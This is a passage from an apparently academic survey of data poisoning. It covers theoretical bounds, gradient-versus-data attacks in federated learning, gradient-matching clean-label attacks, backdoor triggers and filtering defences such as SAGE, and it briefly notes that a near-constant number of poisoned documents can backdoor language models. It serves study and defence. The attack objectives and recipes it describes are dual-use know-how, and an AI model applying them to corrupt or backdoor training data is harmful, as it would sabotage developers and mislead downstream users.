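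But the general argument gives only a minimum for $n$, and the true figure can be much higher when labels are noisy. Suppose an input is labeled "yes" 51% of the time and "no" 49% of the time. A majority vote needs roughly 4,000 examples to find the more common label with 90% reliability. By the conjecture, about 250 poisoned examples should then be enough to change the result from a training set of a million, up to a constant factor. But the majority vote would have about 510,000 "yes" labels and 490,000 "no" labels, and overturning it would take some 20,000 insertions or deletions. The mismatch grows as the labels approach an even split, so no single constant can work for every task. The inverse rule looks most reliable where the right label is nearly certain.

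*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives a full proof of a related result. The attacker replaces a share $\eta$ of the training set to spoil the prediction for one particular input, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The proof assumes that some rule in the class under consideration labels everything correctly. The lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee is then proportional to $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of rules can label in every possible way. Learning such a class to a fixed error rate takes a number of clean examples roughly proportional to $d$, so the tolerable share of poison again falls as the need for clean data rises.

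The theorem is a worst-case result. Hanneke and colleagues chose a difficult data distribution, and poisoning may do less damage on natural data. For a large neural network, $d$ is so big that $\eta d$ exceeds 1 even for a minute share of poison, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The attacker can do more when no rule in the class is perfect. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the best randomised learners then have an extra error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, which is larger than $d\eta$ whenever $d\eta$ is below 1.

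Both the conjecture and the theorem concern an attacker who targets one input at a time, and neither gives the amount of poison needed to ruin overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) makes this objection to the conjecture. Each test input may have its own small set of poison that makes the model misclassify it, but an attacker who wants errors on many inputs needs one set that works on all of them, and such a set may not exist.

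If the conjecture is right, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With $n$ examples in each partition, there are $N/n$ partitions, and the vote tolerates on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples. Strengthening the defence further would then mean finding classifiers that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the small classifiers on automatically varied copies of their images. At about the same accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

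The conjecture still seems to be neither proved in general nor refuted in print. It also limits only how much poison the best possible defence can tolerate, so ordinary training may fail with far less. This happens in language models, where a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor regardless of the size of the training set.

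## Ruining a model's accuracy with poisoned data or corrupted gradients

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can mount an availability attack by sending false gradients, which can reduce a neural network's accuracy to the level of guessing. It is harder to tell whether poisoned data can do equal damage, because most comparisons change both what the attacker sends and when. Gradient attackers usually watch the model and choose a new vector at every step, while data attackers usually prepare their poison once, before training begins. A fair comparison has to separate the effects of these two differences.

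### Why false gradients look stronger

Suppose a server averages gradients from $n$ participants, one of whom is dishonest, and the honest gradients add up to $G$. The dishonest participant can make the average equal any vector $u$ by sending $nu-G$. An attacker who can only estimate $G$ can still bring the average close to $u$. Plain averaging puts no limit on the length or direction of the vector a participant sends.

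An attacker who controls only the data has to find examples whose gradients have the same effect as a corrupted gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) estimates how much harder this should be by counting the values the attacker can adjust. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, while the gradient of the paper's network has 1.6 million components, one for each weight. The attacker would need more than 500 images in a batch just to have as many adjustable values as the gradient has components. Even then, many vectors would be impossible to produce, because the network's structure restricts which gradients an image can generate.

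Poisoned gradients must also be long enough to outweigh the clean ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the batch is poison, reversing the average gradient takes poisoned gradients that oppose the clean ones and are more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as long, which is 4 times at 20% poison and 99 times at 1%. A gradient attacker can simply multiply a vector by 100, but a data attacker needs images that produce gradients that long. However, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured gradients during training and found that those of poisoned examples were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions.

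Research on data forging also suggests that data can imitate a gradient only roughly. In data forging, a model's owner tries to pass off one training set as another by finding different batches with nearly identical gradients. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* reports that current methods cannot match the gradients closely enough to escape detection. An attacker who only wants to ruin accuracy can succeed with a much looser match.

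### A proof of equivalence for convex models

For some models, the apparent advantage of gradients disappears. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each participant $n$ has a dataset $D_n$ and a local model $\theta_n$, and all of them share a global model $\rho$. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may send anything at all.) Training minimises

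$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n,D_n)+\sum_n R(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where $L_n$ measures how badly a local model fits its owner's data, and $R$ penalises distance between the local and global models. The attacker is one participant who wants the global model to end at a chosen target. The theorem has five premises:

1. Every local loss $L_n$ is convex, or bowl-shaped.
2. Enough data settles a participant's own model. Whatever the others do, a participant who supplies enough examples labelled by some preferred model will, with high probability, get a local model as close to it as they like. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.
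3. The penalty $R$ is the distance between the two models, its square, or a smoothed version of the distance.
4. The learning rate stays constant.
5. The attacker's false gradients settle down to a limit as training goes on.

Under these premises, a gradient attack can drive the global model to the target if and only if the model can be brought arbitrarily close to the target with some choice of dataset.

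The proof passes through a third kind of attack, in which the attacker pretends to hold a particular local model and never updates it. Take the squared penalty, $R=\lambda|\rho-\theta|^2$. A local model $\theta$ then contributes the gradient $2\lambda(\rho-\theta)$ to the global model. If a gradient attack settles at $g_\infty$ while the global model settles at $\rho_\infty$, the attacker can get the same pull by pretending to hold

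$$\theta=\rho_\infty-\frac{g_\infty}{2\lambda}.$$

The attacker next invents a large set of inputs and labels them with this pretend model. By the second premise, honest training on that data produces a local model very close to it. By continuity, the global model then ends very close to the target. Conversely, any poisoned dataset produces some local model, and the gradients that follow from that model are a gradient attack.

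Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the construction on linear classification of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The attacker achieved the complete relabelling with 2,000 poisoned images, or 3.3% of the honest data. Those images had pixel values outside the normal range, and a version restricted to valid values needed significantly more images. For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it.

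The squared penalty puts no upper limit on a participant's pull on the global model. Using the plain distance as the penalty instead caps that pull at $\lambda$, and the underlying gradient attack failed under this penalty in the digit experiment.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences against gradient attacks also apply to defences against data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ participants are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee a global model closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest participants. With one dishonest participant and ten honest ones, that is a tenth of the largest disagreement. Data poisoning is also harder to expose than a gradient attack, since the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and show that every computation on it was correct.

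The theorem does not apply to deep networks. Their losses are not convex, and the second premise also fails because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. No amount of data can therefore single out one set of weights. The theory can still cover the last layer if the victim freezes all the others, because the last layer alone is a linear model. The attacker then has to find inputs that the frozen layers map to the internal values the attack requires, which may take a generative model.

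The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker may need, even for models within its scope. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows that, for some data distributions, a gradient attack causes a strictly larger generalisation error (the gap between performance on training data and on new data) than the worst possible data poisoning. The two errors shrink at different rates, so they differ by more than a constant factor. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns which target models an attacker can reach, while this result concerns how well the trained model generalises.

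### Turning malicious gradients into images

There is no theorem for ordinary deep networks, so Bouaziz and colleagues ran experiments. They gave the gradient attacker and the data attacker the same knowledge and timing. Both know the network's current weights, the update rule and the averaging rule, but they can't see the clean batch, so they estimate its gradient from a separate set of similar images. At every training step, each may add new poison making up 1% to 48% of the combined batch. The data attacker must submit valid images with valid labels.

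The study used three gradient attacks:

- Gradient ascent makes the average gradient of the batch point exactly opposite to the clean one, so that training climbs the loss instead of descending.
- Orthogonal gradient makes the average point at right angles to the clean gradient, which should stall training.
- Little is Enough sends $g_a-z\sigma$, where $g_a$ is the estimated clean gradient, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each component across clean examples, and $z$ is the multiple that shifts the server's result the most. Its inventors designed it to slip past defences that discard outliers.

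To turn an attack into images, Bouaziz and colleagues borrowed gradient inversion from research on privacy. There, a spy who sees a gradient adjusts a made-up image until its gradient matches, and so recovers somebody's private photograph. The spy knows that a matching image exists, because a real image produced the gradient. A malicious gradient comes with no such assurance. The attacker therefore looks for the best available imitation by minimising a score at each training step. For gradient ascent, the score is the cosine of the angle between the poisoned average and the clean gradient, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed. For the orthogonal attack it is the square of that cosine. For Little is Enough it is

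$$\big|g_p-(g_a-z\sigma)\big|^2,$$

where $g_p$ is the average gradient of the poisoned images. After each adjustment, the attacker clips the pixels back to their permitted range.

In a preliminary toy experiment, a small network learned XOR, the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is high. One more training step on data containing 10% mislabelled poison cut its accuracy to near chance. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that XOR is unusually fragile because flipping a label has a disproportionately large effect on it.

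The main experiments used CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate. Bouaziz and colleagues divided the images into training, validation and auxiliary sets, and gave the attacker the auxiliary set. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) at the learning rate that worked best without an attack. They ran each setting four times, each with new starting weights and a new division of the images.

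Under plain averaging, all three gradient attacks held the network to between 9.8% and 10.3% accuracy, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the batch. Poisoned images were less reliable. At 1%, the image versions of gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most. The image version of Little is Enough did far more damage, and three of its four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged. The difference may come from what the images are optimized to do. A larger $z$ always shifts a plain average further, so the images for Little is Enough need very large gradients, while the other two attacks score images only on the direction of the average gradient.

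In the version published in December 2025, Bouaziz and colleagues call this a "worst-case" availability attack. Their attacker reads the weights and writes new images for every batch. Over 50 epochs, 1% of every batch adds up to about 50 times as many different images as 1% of a fixed dataset. This attacker could also resubmit the same images every epoch, so the best attack of this kind does at least as much damage as any poison fixed in advance could. The three diverging runs therefore do not show that someone could ruin the model by publishing 1% of its dataset in advance.

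The attack did the most damage when pixels in the poisoned images could take any value, less when the images had to be valid, and the least when each had to stay close to a real photograph. The victim can limit the damage by keeping the weights from the best point in the training run instead of the last ones, but with 1% poison, accuracy was still well below normal even at that point.

### Robust averaging and the optimiser

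A server can replace the plain average with a rule that ignores suspicious gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues tested MultiKrum, which scores each gradient by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and averages only those with the lowest scores. They set it to tolerate up to 10% of malicious gradients. The table shows the best validation accuracy under each gradient attack:

| Gradient attack | 1% of batch | 5% | 10% | 20% |
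|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| Little is Enough | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

MultiKrum blocked the cruder attacks as long as the attacker stayed below the tolerance, but Little is Enough got through at 1%. At 5%, the image version of Little is Enough drastically reduced accuracy, and MultiKrum accepted 91% of its poisoned images, compared with a fraction of 1% for the image version of gradient ascent. Getting images past the filter did not guarantee that the attack worked. At 1%, MultiKrum accepted 92% of the Little is Enough images, and overall it made the model more robust, though slightly less accurate.

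The choice of optimiser made an even clearer difference. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so an unusually long gradient cannot cause an equally long step. None of the image attacks destroyed the convolutional network under Adam, although they did delay it. This table gives the best validation accuracy and the epoch at which the network reached it:

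| Poisoned share of each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

With gradient ascent at 20%, the network lost only six points of accuracy but took more than eight times as many epochs to reach its best accuracy. That delay alone could be a serious loss for someone paying for a large training run.

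Adam is not a general defence. True gradient attacks cut the same network's accuracy to 10% under Adam, even when corrupted gradients made up only 1% of the batch. Adam limits the size of a step but not its direction, which an attacker who can send any vector can control. Bouaziz and colleagues also used Adam to train a small vision transformer, another type of image network. The image versions of gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack did make it useless, but only at much higher shares of poison.

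Clipping shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, which limits the attacker in a similar way. Hong and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model trained on photographs of dresses and coats, adding poison equal to 40% of the clean data. When the attacker flipped labels at random, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping gave no protection against the strongest attack they tried, where the loss was 17.8% without it and 21.7% with a tight limit.

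### Changing only the labels

An attacker who can watch training may not need to alter the images. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the weights and gradients at every round but can change only some labels. Each example offers just one gradient per class, so the attacker has very few to choose from.

For softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, they found the best choice for a single round exactly. The attacker wants the poisoned gradient to agree as little as possible with the clean gradient $\Delta$, as measured by their inner product. Write $\Delta_c$ for the part of $\Delta$ that belongs to class $c$. Changing an example's label from $y$ to $c$ lowers the inner product in proportion to

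$$\langle\Delta_c,x\rangle-\langle\Delta_y,x\rangle.$$

The attacker finds the class that makes this largest for each example, ranks the examples by the result, and flips labels from the top of the list until the budget runs out. Because the contributions of different examples add up, no other selection can do better in that round. The selection may still be poor for the whole run, since the rule ignores later rounds.

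In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips did more damage than the same number of random ones, and the effect was visible with 5% of labels changed. For a given number of flips, an attacker generally did more damage with access to a larger part of the batch than by flipping a larger share of the labels in a small part, because a wider choice of examples is more likely to include some whose labels matter.

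El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derived the rule for plain averaging but also tried it on a two-layer network protected by robust averaging. One defence took the median of each gradient component, and the other discarded the top and bottom 10% of values before averaging. The label flips did almost as much damage as Little is Enough gradients. They probably got past the defences because genuine images with permitted labels produce gradients that don't stand out. The comparison slightly favours label flipping because it sets the share of flipped labels equal to the share of dishonest participants. An attacker who flips only some of the labels within reach has access to a larger share of the batch than the share flipped.

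### Poison fixed before training

Label flipping looks much weaker when the attacker has to choose the flips in advance. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, flipped examples equal to 3% of the clean set lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.01 points and a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.16 points. Even when the flipped examples matched the clean ones in number, the MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points. These flips followed a fixed rule and were not optimised, so the stronger results from El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi reflect both better selection and better timing.

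The same paper's own attack optimises the images without changing their labels. It treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. A separate network generates the poison, and the attacker improves that network by calculating how the poison will shift the victim's weights. The victim then trains a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. With 3% poison, the MNIST networks lost 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network fell from 69.4% to 65.2%, and ResNet-18 fell from 95.0% to 89.4%. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

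This attacker has to know the victim's architecture or guess it well. MNIST poison made for logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.8 points but lowered the accuracy of neural networks by less than 0.3. Poison made for the convolutional network transferred much better and reduced the accuracy of all three models by at least 1.1 points. Known defences barely helped. The best of them, which removes examples with outlying gradients, reduced the damage by an eighth to a quarter.

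In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues reported a much stronger fixed attack. Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) cut accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. They differentiated through whole training runs to adjust every pixel of the poison in the direction that raises the final model's loss on held-out images. For each adjustment, they trained a new model from new random weights on reshuffled data, so the poison could not depend on a single run.

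They had adjusted the training procedure to make these calculations reliable, for example by scaling down the network's final outputs. An attacker can't count on a victim doing that, but the same poisoned images still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% in an ordinary training run. Gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same comparison. Unlike the main tests by Lu and colleagues, this comparison allowed only valid pixel values.

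Engstrom and colleagues' poison also did more damage than some of the poison that Bouaziz and colleagues renewed at every step. When the latter trained a network with Adam, fresh poison making up 5% of the images lowered accuracy by less than two points. The networks and training procedures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, copying a gradient attack one step at a time seems to be a poor use of poisoned data, and planning for the whole run seems to work better. The best attack that renews its poison may therefore be much stronger than any tested so far. Fixed poison remains far from a complete availability attack, since the poisoned network's 78% accuracy is still nearly eight times what guessing would achieve.

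## Planting chosen errors and hidden triggers

Planting one chosen error, or a backdoor that causes errors only when a trigger is present, is easier than ruining a model with an availability attack. Clean data hardly covers the inputs that chosen errors and backdoors target, so a small amount of poison can determine how the model responds to them. An availability attack has to outweigh plentiful clean data on ordinary inputs.

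Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, give a formula for this. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training examples is poison, all of it labelled $t$, and that the victim's model learns the exact proportion of labels at every input. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean inputs at $x$, $\tilde p(x)$ the density of poisoned inputs there, and $\mu(x)$ the probability of label $t$ in the clean data. The trained model then gives $t$ the probability

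$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\mu(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}.$$

Suppose the poisoning rate is 1% and the clean label of an input $x$ is never $t$, so $\mu(x)=0$. If clean and poisoned inputs are equally dense near $x$, the model gives $t$ a probability of 1%. If clean inputs are a thousand times rarer there than poisoned ones, the probability is 91%. Inputs with no poison near them keep their clean labels. Placing the poison far from the clean data therefore makes the attack more reliable and does less damage to clean accuracy. Real networks don't learn exact proportions, and they carry over what they learn from one input to similar ones, but the formula explains why a poisoning rate that barely affects ordinary accuracy can be enough for a backdoor.

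### One chosen error, without a trigger

Suppose that an attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag as safe. The simplest method is to add a picture of the bag to the training set with the label "safe", but a human checker might notice the wrong label. In the clean-label version of the attack, the attacker may only make small changes to pictures that really do show safe bags. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as a problem with two levels:

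$$\min_{\Delta}\;L\big(f(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the target image, $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and $\Delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$. The change is zero for all but $P$ of the $N$ images, and no pixel in those $P$ images may change by more than $\epsilon$ on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of changes, which affect the model's prediction for the target image only through the weights that training produces.

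To solve this directly, the attacker would have to work out how each pixel affects the model that a whole training run produces. *MetaPoison* approximates this by looking a few training steps ahead in 24 models at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of normal training. Their own method, gradient matching, needs a single trained model and roughly the time of one epoch.

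It starts from the gradient that the forbidden example would produce. If the victim trained on the target image with the wrong label, that gradient would push the weights towards the error. The attacker can't supply the example, but can alter other images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. With the weights fixed at those of a cleanly trained model, the attacker minimises

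$$1-\frac{\big\langle g(x^t,y^{\text{adv}}),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}g(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i)\big\rangle}{\big|g(x^t,y^{\text{adv}})\big|\;\big|\sum_{i=1}^{P}g(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i)\big|},$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss on one example. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is zero when they point the same way. It ignores length because gradients change greatly in size during training, and no set of images could match the length at every stage.

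Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. But the attack enforces alignment at only one set of weights, and a victim's model trained from random weights passes through many others. So they measured the alignment during training. It stayed positive on average in every epoch for a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data but was consistently negative for one trained on clean data, so clean training was pushing the network away from the error the attacker wanted.

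The tests covered ten pairs of target image and wrong label, each on eight newly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned (500) and pixel changes of up to 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18. *MetaPoison* succeeded 42.5% of the time, and two older methods, which move the poisoned images close to the target in the network's last layer of internal features, succeeded less than 4% of the time. These older methods suit a victim who fine-tunes a network with nearly fixed features. When training starts from scratch, the features change and the poisoned images no longer lie close to the target.

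The attack always worked when the victim trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images. When the victim used augmentation and the attacker hadn't planned for it, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose back to about 91% when the attacker applied the same random shifts and flips while making the poison.

Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet's images (about 640 of 1.28 million), changing pixel values by up to 8, and forced the chosen error in 80% of attempts on a ResNet-18. Making the poison took less than four GPU hours. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. The wrong label was among the model's five most likely predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

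### The same attacks under common conditions

Researchers choose the victims on which they test their attacks, and the choice has a large effect on the results. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original experiments for four clean-label attacks, then tested these and two newer attacks under common rules. The rules allowed 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 and 250 for TinyImageNet when the victim trains from scratch, and pixel changes of up to 8. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they allowed 25 poisoned images among 2,500. The table gives attack success rates.

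| Attack | Aim | Original conditions | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a network the attacker knows | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an unknown network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One image | 92% | 1.3% | 4% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | One image | 88% | 0.7% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | One image | not run | 2.3% | 44% | 85% | 8.5% |
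| Gradient matching | One image | not run | 26% | 32% | not run | not run |
| Clean-label backdoor | Trigger | 86% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Trigger | 69% | 2.7% | 0% | 10% | 9.5% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues traced the drop by changing one condition at a time. Augmentation cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Replacing an older network with a ResNet-18 cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate to 18%. Some of the original "clean" images were altered so much that a person could no longer tell what they showed. Feature collision also depended on the exact target picture, and it worked only 7% of the time when they mirrored the target. That is a serious weakness for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object, since every photo of the object will be slightly different.

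Later attacks succeeded far more often. Geiping and colleagues raised gradient matching's success rate to 41% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark by preparing the poison on six networks of three kinds instead of one. In *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues ran gradient matching with 500 poisoned images against a ResNet-18 whose architecture and training procedure the attacker knew. It succeeded in 75% of 20 trials with pixel changes of up to 8, and in all 20 with changes of up to 22. They also ran four newer clean-label backdoors, again with 500 poisoned images, which succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered test images. These backdoors kept the trigger designs from their own papers, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 1% and 2.7% in the table, but the low figures of 2020 clearly don't reflect a limit on clean-label poison.

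### Why a wrongly labelled patch works so well

Backdoors with wrong labels do not have this difficulty. In the *DSA* experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the *BadNets* attack and gave every marked image the same target label. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 96% of triggered test images for MNIST, 99% for German traffic signs and 100% for CIFAR-10.

This attack works because the training set contains both clean and poisoned examples. A marked 3 has the wrong label, but thousands of unmarked 3s have the same strokes and the right label. Any weight change that turns those strokes into evidence for the wrong label raises the loss on all the clean 3s, so training reverses it. The model instead learns to associate the wrong label with the mark, which clean images lack.

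With clean labels, this contrast is missing. If a marked photograph of a dog is labelled "dog", the network can learn the label from the dog without using the mark. The clean-label backdoor in the table is meant to prevent this by making the photograph harder for a network to recognise before adding the patch.

### Room for a second rule

A backdoored model needs enough capacity to learn two rules, one for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) calls this memorisation capacity and defines it for a family of classifiers, a true labelling rule and a distribution of clean data. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs for which the family can give each set any label, in every combination, while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. It is never larger than the VC dimension, which measures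 the family's capacity without requiring agreement on clean data.

For example, suppose the clean inputs are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Since the second coordinate of every clean input is zero, the clean data fixes the sign of $w_1$ but doesn't constrain $w_2$. The attacker's trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate, turning $(-1,0)$ into $(-1,1)$, which the attacker labels $+1$. The weights $w=(1,3)$ give this poisoned input a score of $-1+3=2$, so the classifier predicts $+1$, and they still give the clean inputs scores of $1$ and $-1$. In general, if clean data fills only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions that a linear classifier can use, the memorisation capacity for triggers of this kind is at least $d-s$, which is 1 in this example.

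Now suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc around the origin, and the true label is still the sign of $x_1$. To label $(-1,1)$ as $+1$, the boundary has to tilt by more than 45 degrees, which mislabels more than a quarter of the disc. Any tilt mislabels some clean inputs, so the memorisation capacity is zero.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists exactly when this capacity, measured on the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least one. Their proof assumes that the victim picks any classifier with the fewest training errors. How many poisoned examples suffice depends on the family of classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. When a linear classifier has many more dimensions than the data uses, even a random direction makes a good trigger, so the attacker needs to know very little about the clean data.

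The impossibility half of the theorem rules out only attacks in which the classifier makes no errors on the clean and poisoned training data together. When the capacity is zero, an attacker may still be able to plant a backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy. The theorem also offers little reassurance about large networks, which can fit even randomly labelled data and so have a lot of spare capacity.

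A victim can do better if they know that the clean classes lie at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary and that triggers move an input by no more than $\gamma$. They can then look for a classifier that labels every training example correctly and keeps it at least $\gamma$ from the boundary. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 1, and only $w=(1,0)$ keeps the two clean points far enough away, but it puts the poisoned point on the wrong side. The search therefore fails, which reveals that something is wrong with the data. Manoj and Blum prove that this happens in general, given enough clean and poisoned examples. Under similar assumptions, they also show that finding the poisoned examples and training a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems, because a method for solving either one can be used to solve the other.

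### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without such knowledge, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, in a set of animal photographs, every picture with a small yellow square in the corner might have the label "cow". An attacker may have added the squares, or one photographer may have taken pictures only of cows, with a camera that prints a yellow square. The dataset is the same in both cases, so no method that looks only at the dataset can tell them apart.

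Models that nobody has attacked can also have backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor in networks trained on clean data, including small patches that push many images towards one class. Finding a working trigger in a model therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned it.

Every filter for poisoned examples relies on an assumption about what poison looks like, whether or not its designers state it. Many filters assume that poisoned examples are outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a detection method with a guarantee that holds when this is true. An attacker can try to break either assumption. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones in the network's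 feature space, so outlier filters did little better than random guessing. Differential privacy, which limits and blurs the influence of every example, did work, but bringing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20%.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

An expert can also supply the missing information by examining some of the training data. Earlier defences of this kind typically used 100 to 10,000 examples that someone had verified as clean. Han and colleagues used 22 examples, consisting of two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two images that the expert had confirmed as poisoned.

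With so few examples, a classifier trained to recognise poison would simply memorise them. Their method, SAGE, therefore trains nothing on the verified set. It uses a network trained beforehand on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, to turn each image into a list of numbers $z$. Each unverified image $i$ then gets the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}},$$

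where $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ determines how strongly the nearest images dominate. The score is a weighted average of the expert's verdicts, and the defender deletes the image if it reaches one half.

Against gradient matching, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and deleted fewer than 900 of the 50,000 images in total. The attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to at most 5%. EPIC, an earlier defence that drops examples with isolated gradients during training, cut the success rate to 5–10% but deleted about 20,000 images. Clean accuracy with SAGE fell from about 95% to 90%, which seems too large a drop to result from losing 2% of the images. A different filter in the same tests deleted fewer than 250 images and ended at about the same accuracy, so the way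 the networks were retrained may be the cause.

SAGE was less successful against the four backdoors, reducing their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. FLARE, a rival filter, reduced all four rates further, to 5–10%, but it deleted so much data that clean accuracy fell to around 50%.

Finding the two confirmed poisoned images takes the most work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to look at about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels. With that miss rate, an inspector would need to look at about 1,400 images and would wrongly mark many poisoned ones as clean. SAGE assumes that the verified labels are right, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when some are wrong. They also didn't test an attacker who makes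 the poisoned images differ from one another, which would undermine the method because it finds poison by its similarity to known poison.

Text is also hard to filter because a dataset can pass on a trait that no single example displays. The LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes such an attack, which gets past even unrealistically strong filters.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

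Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poisoned examples had little effect alone but planted a backdoor once the training set also contained enough clean examples of the same kind. In such cases, taking clean data away can make a poisoned set look harmless. Filters usually judge examples one at a time or by comparison with others, on the assumption that this can't happen.

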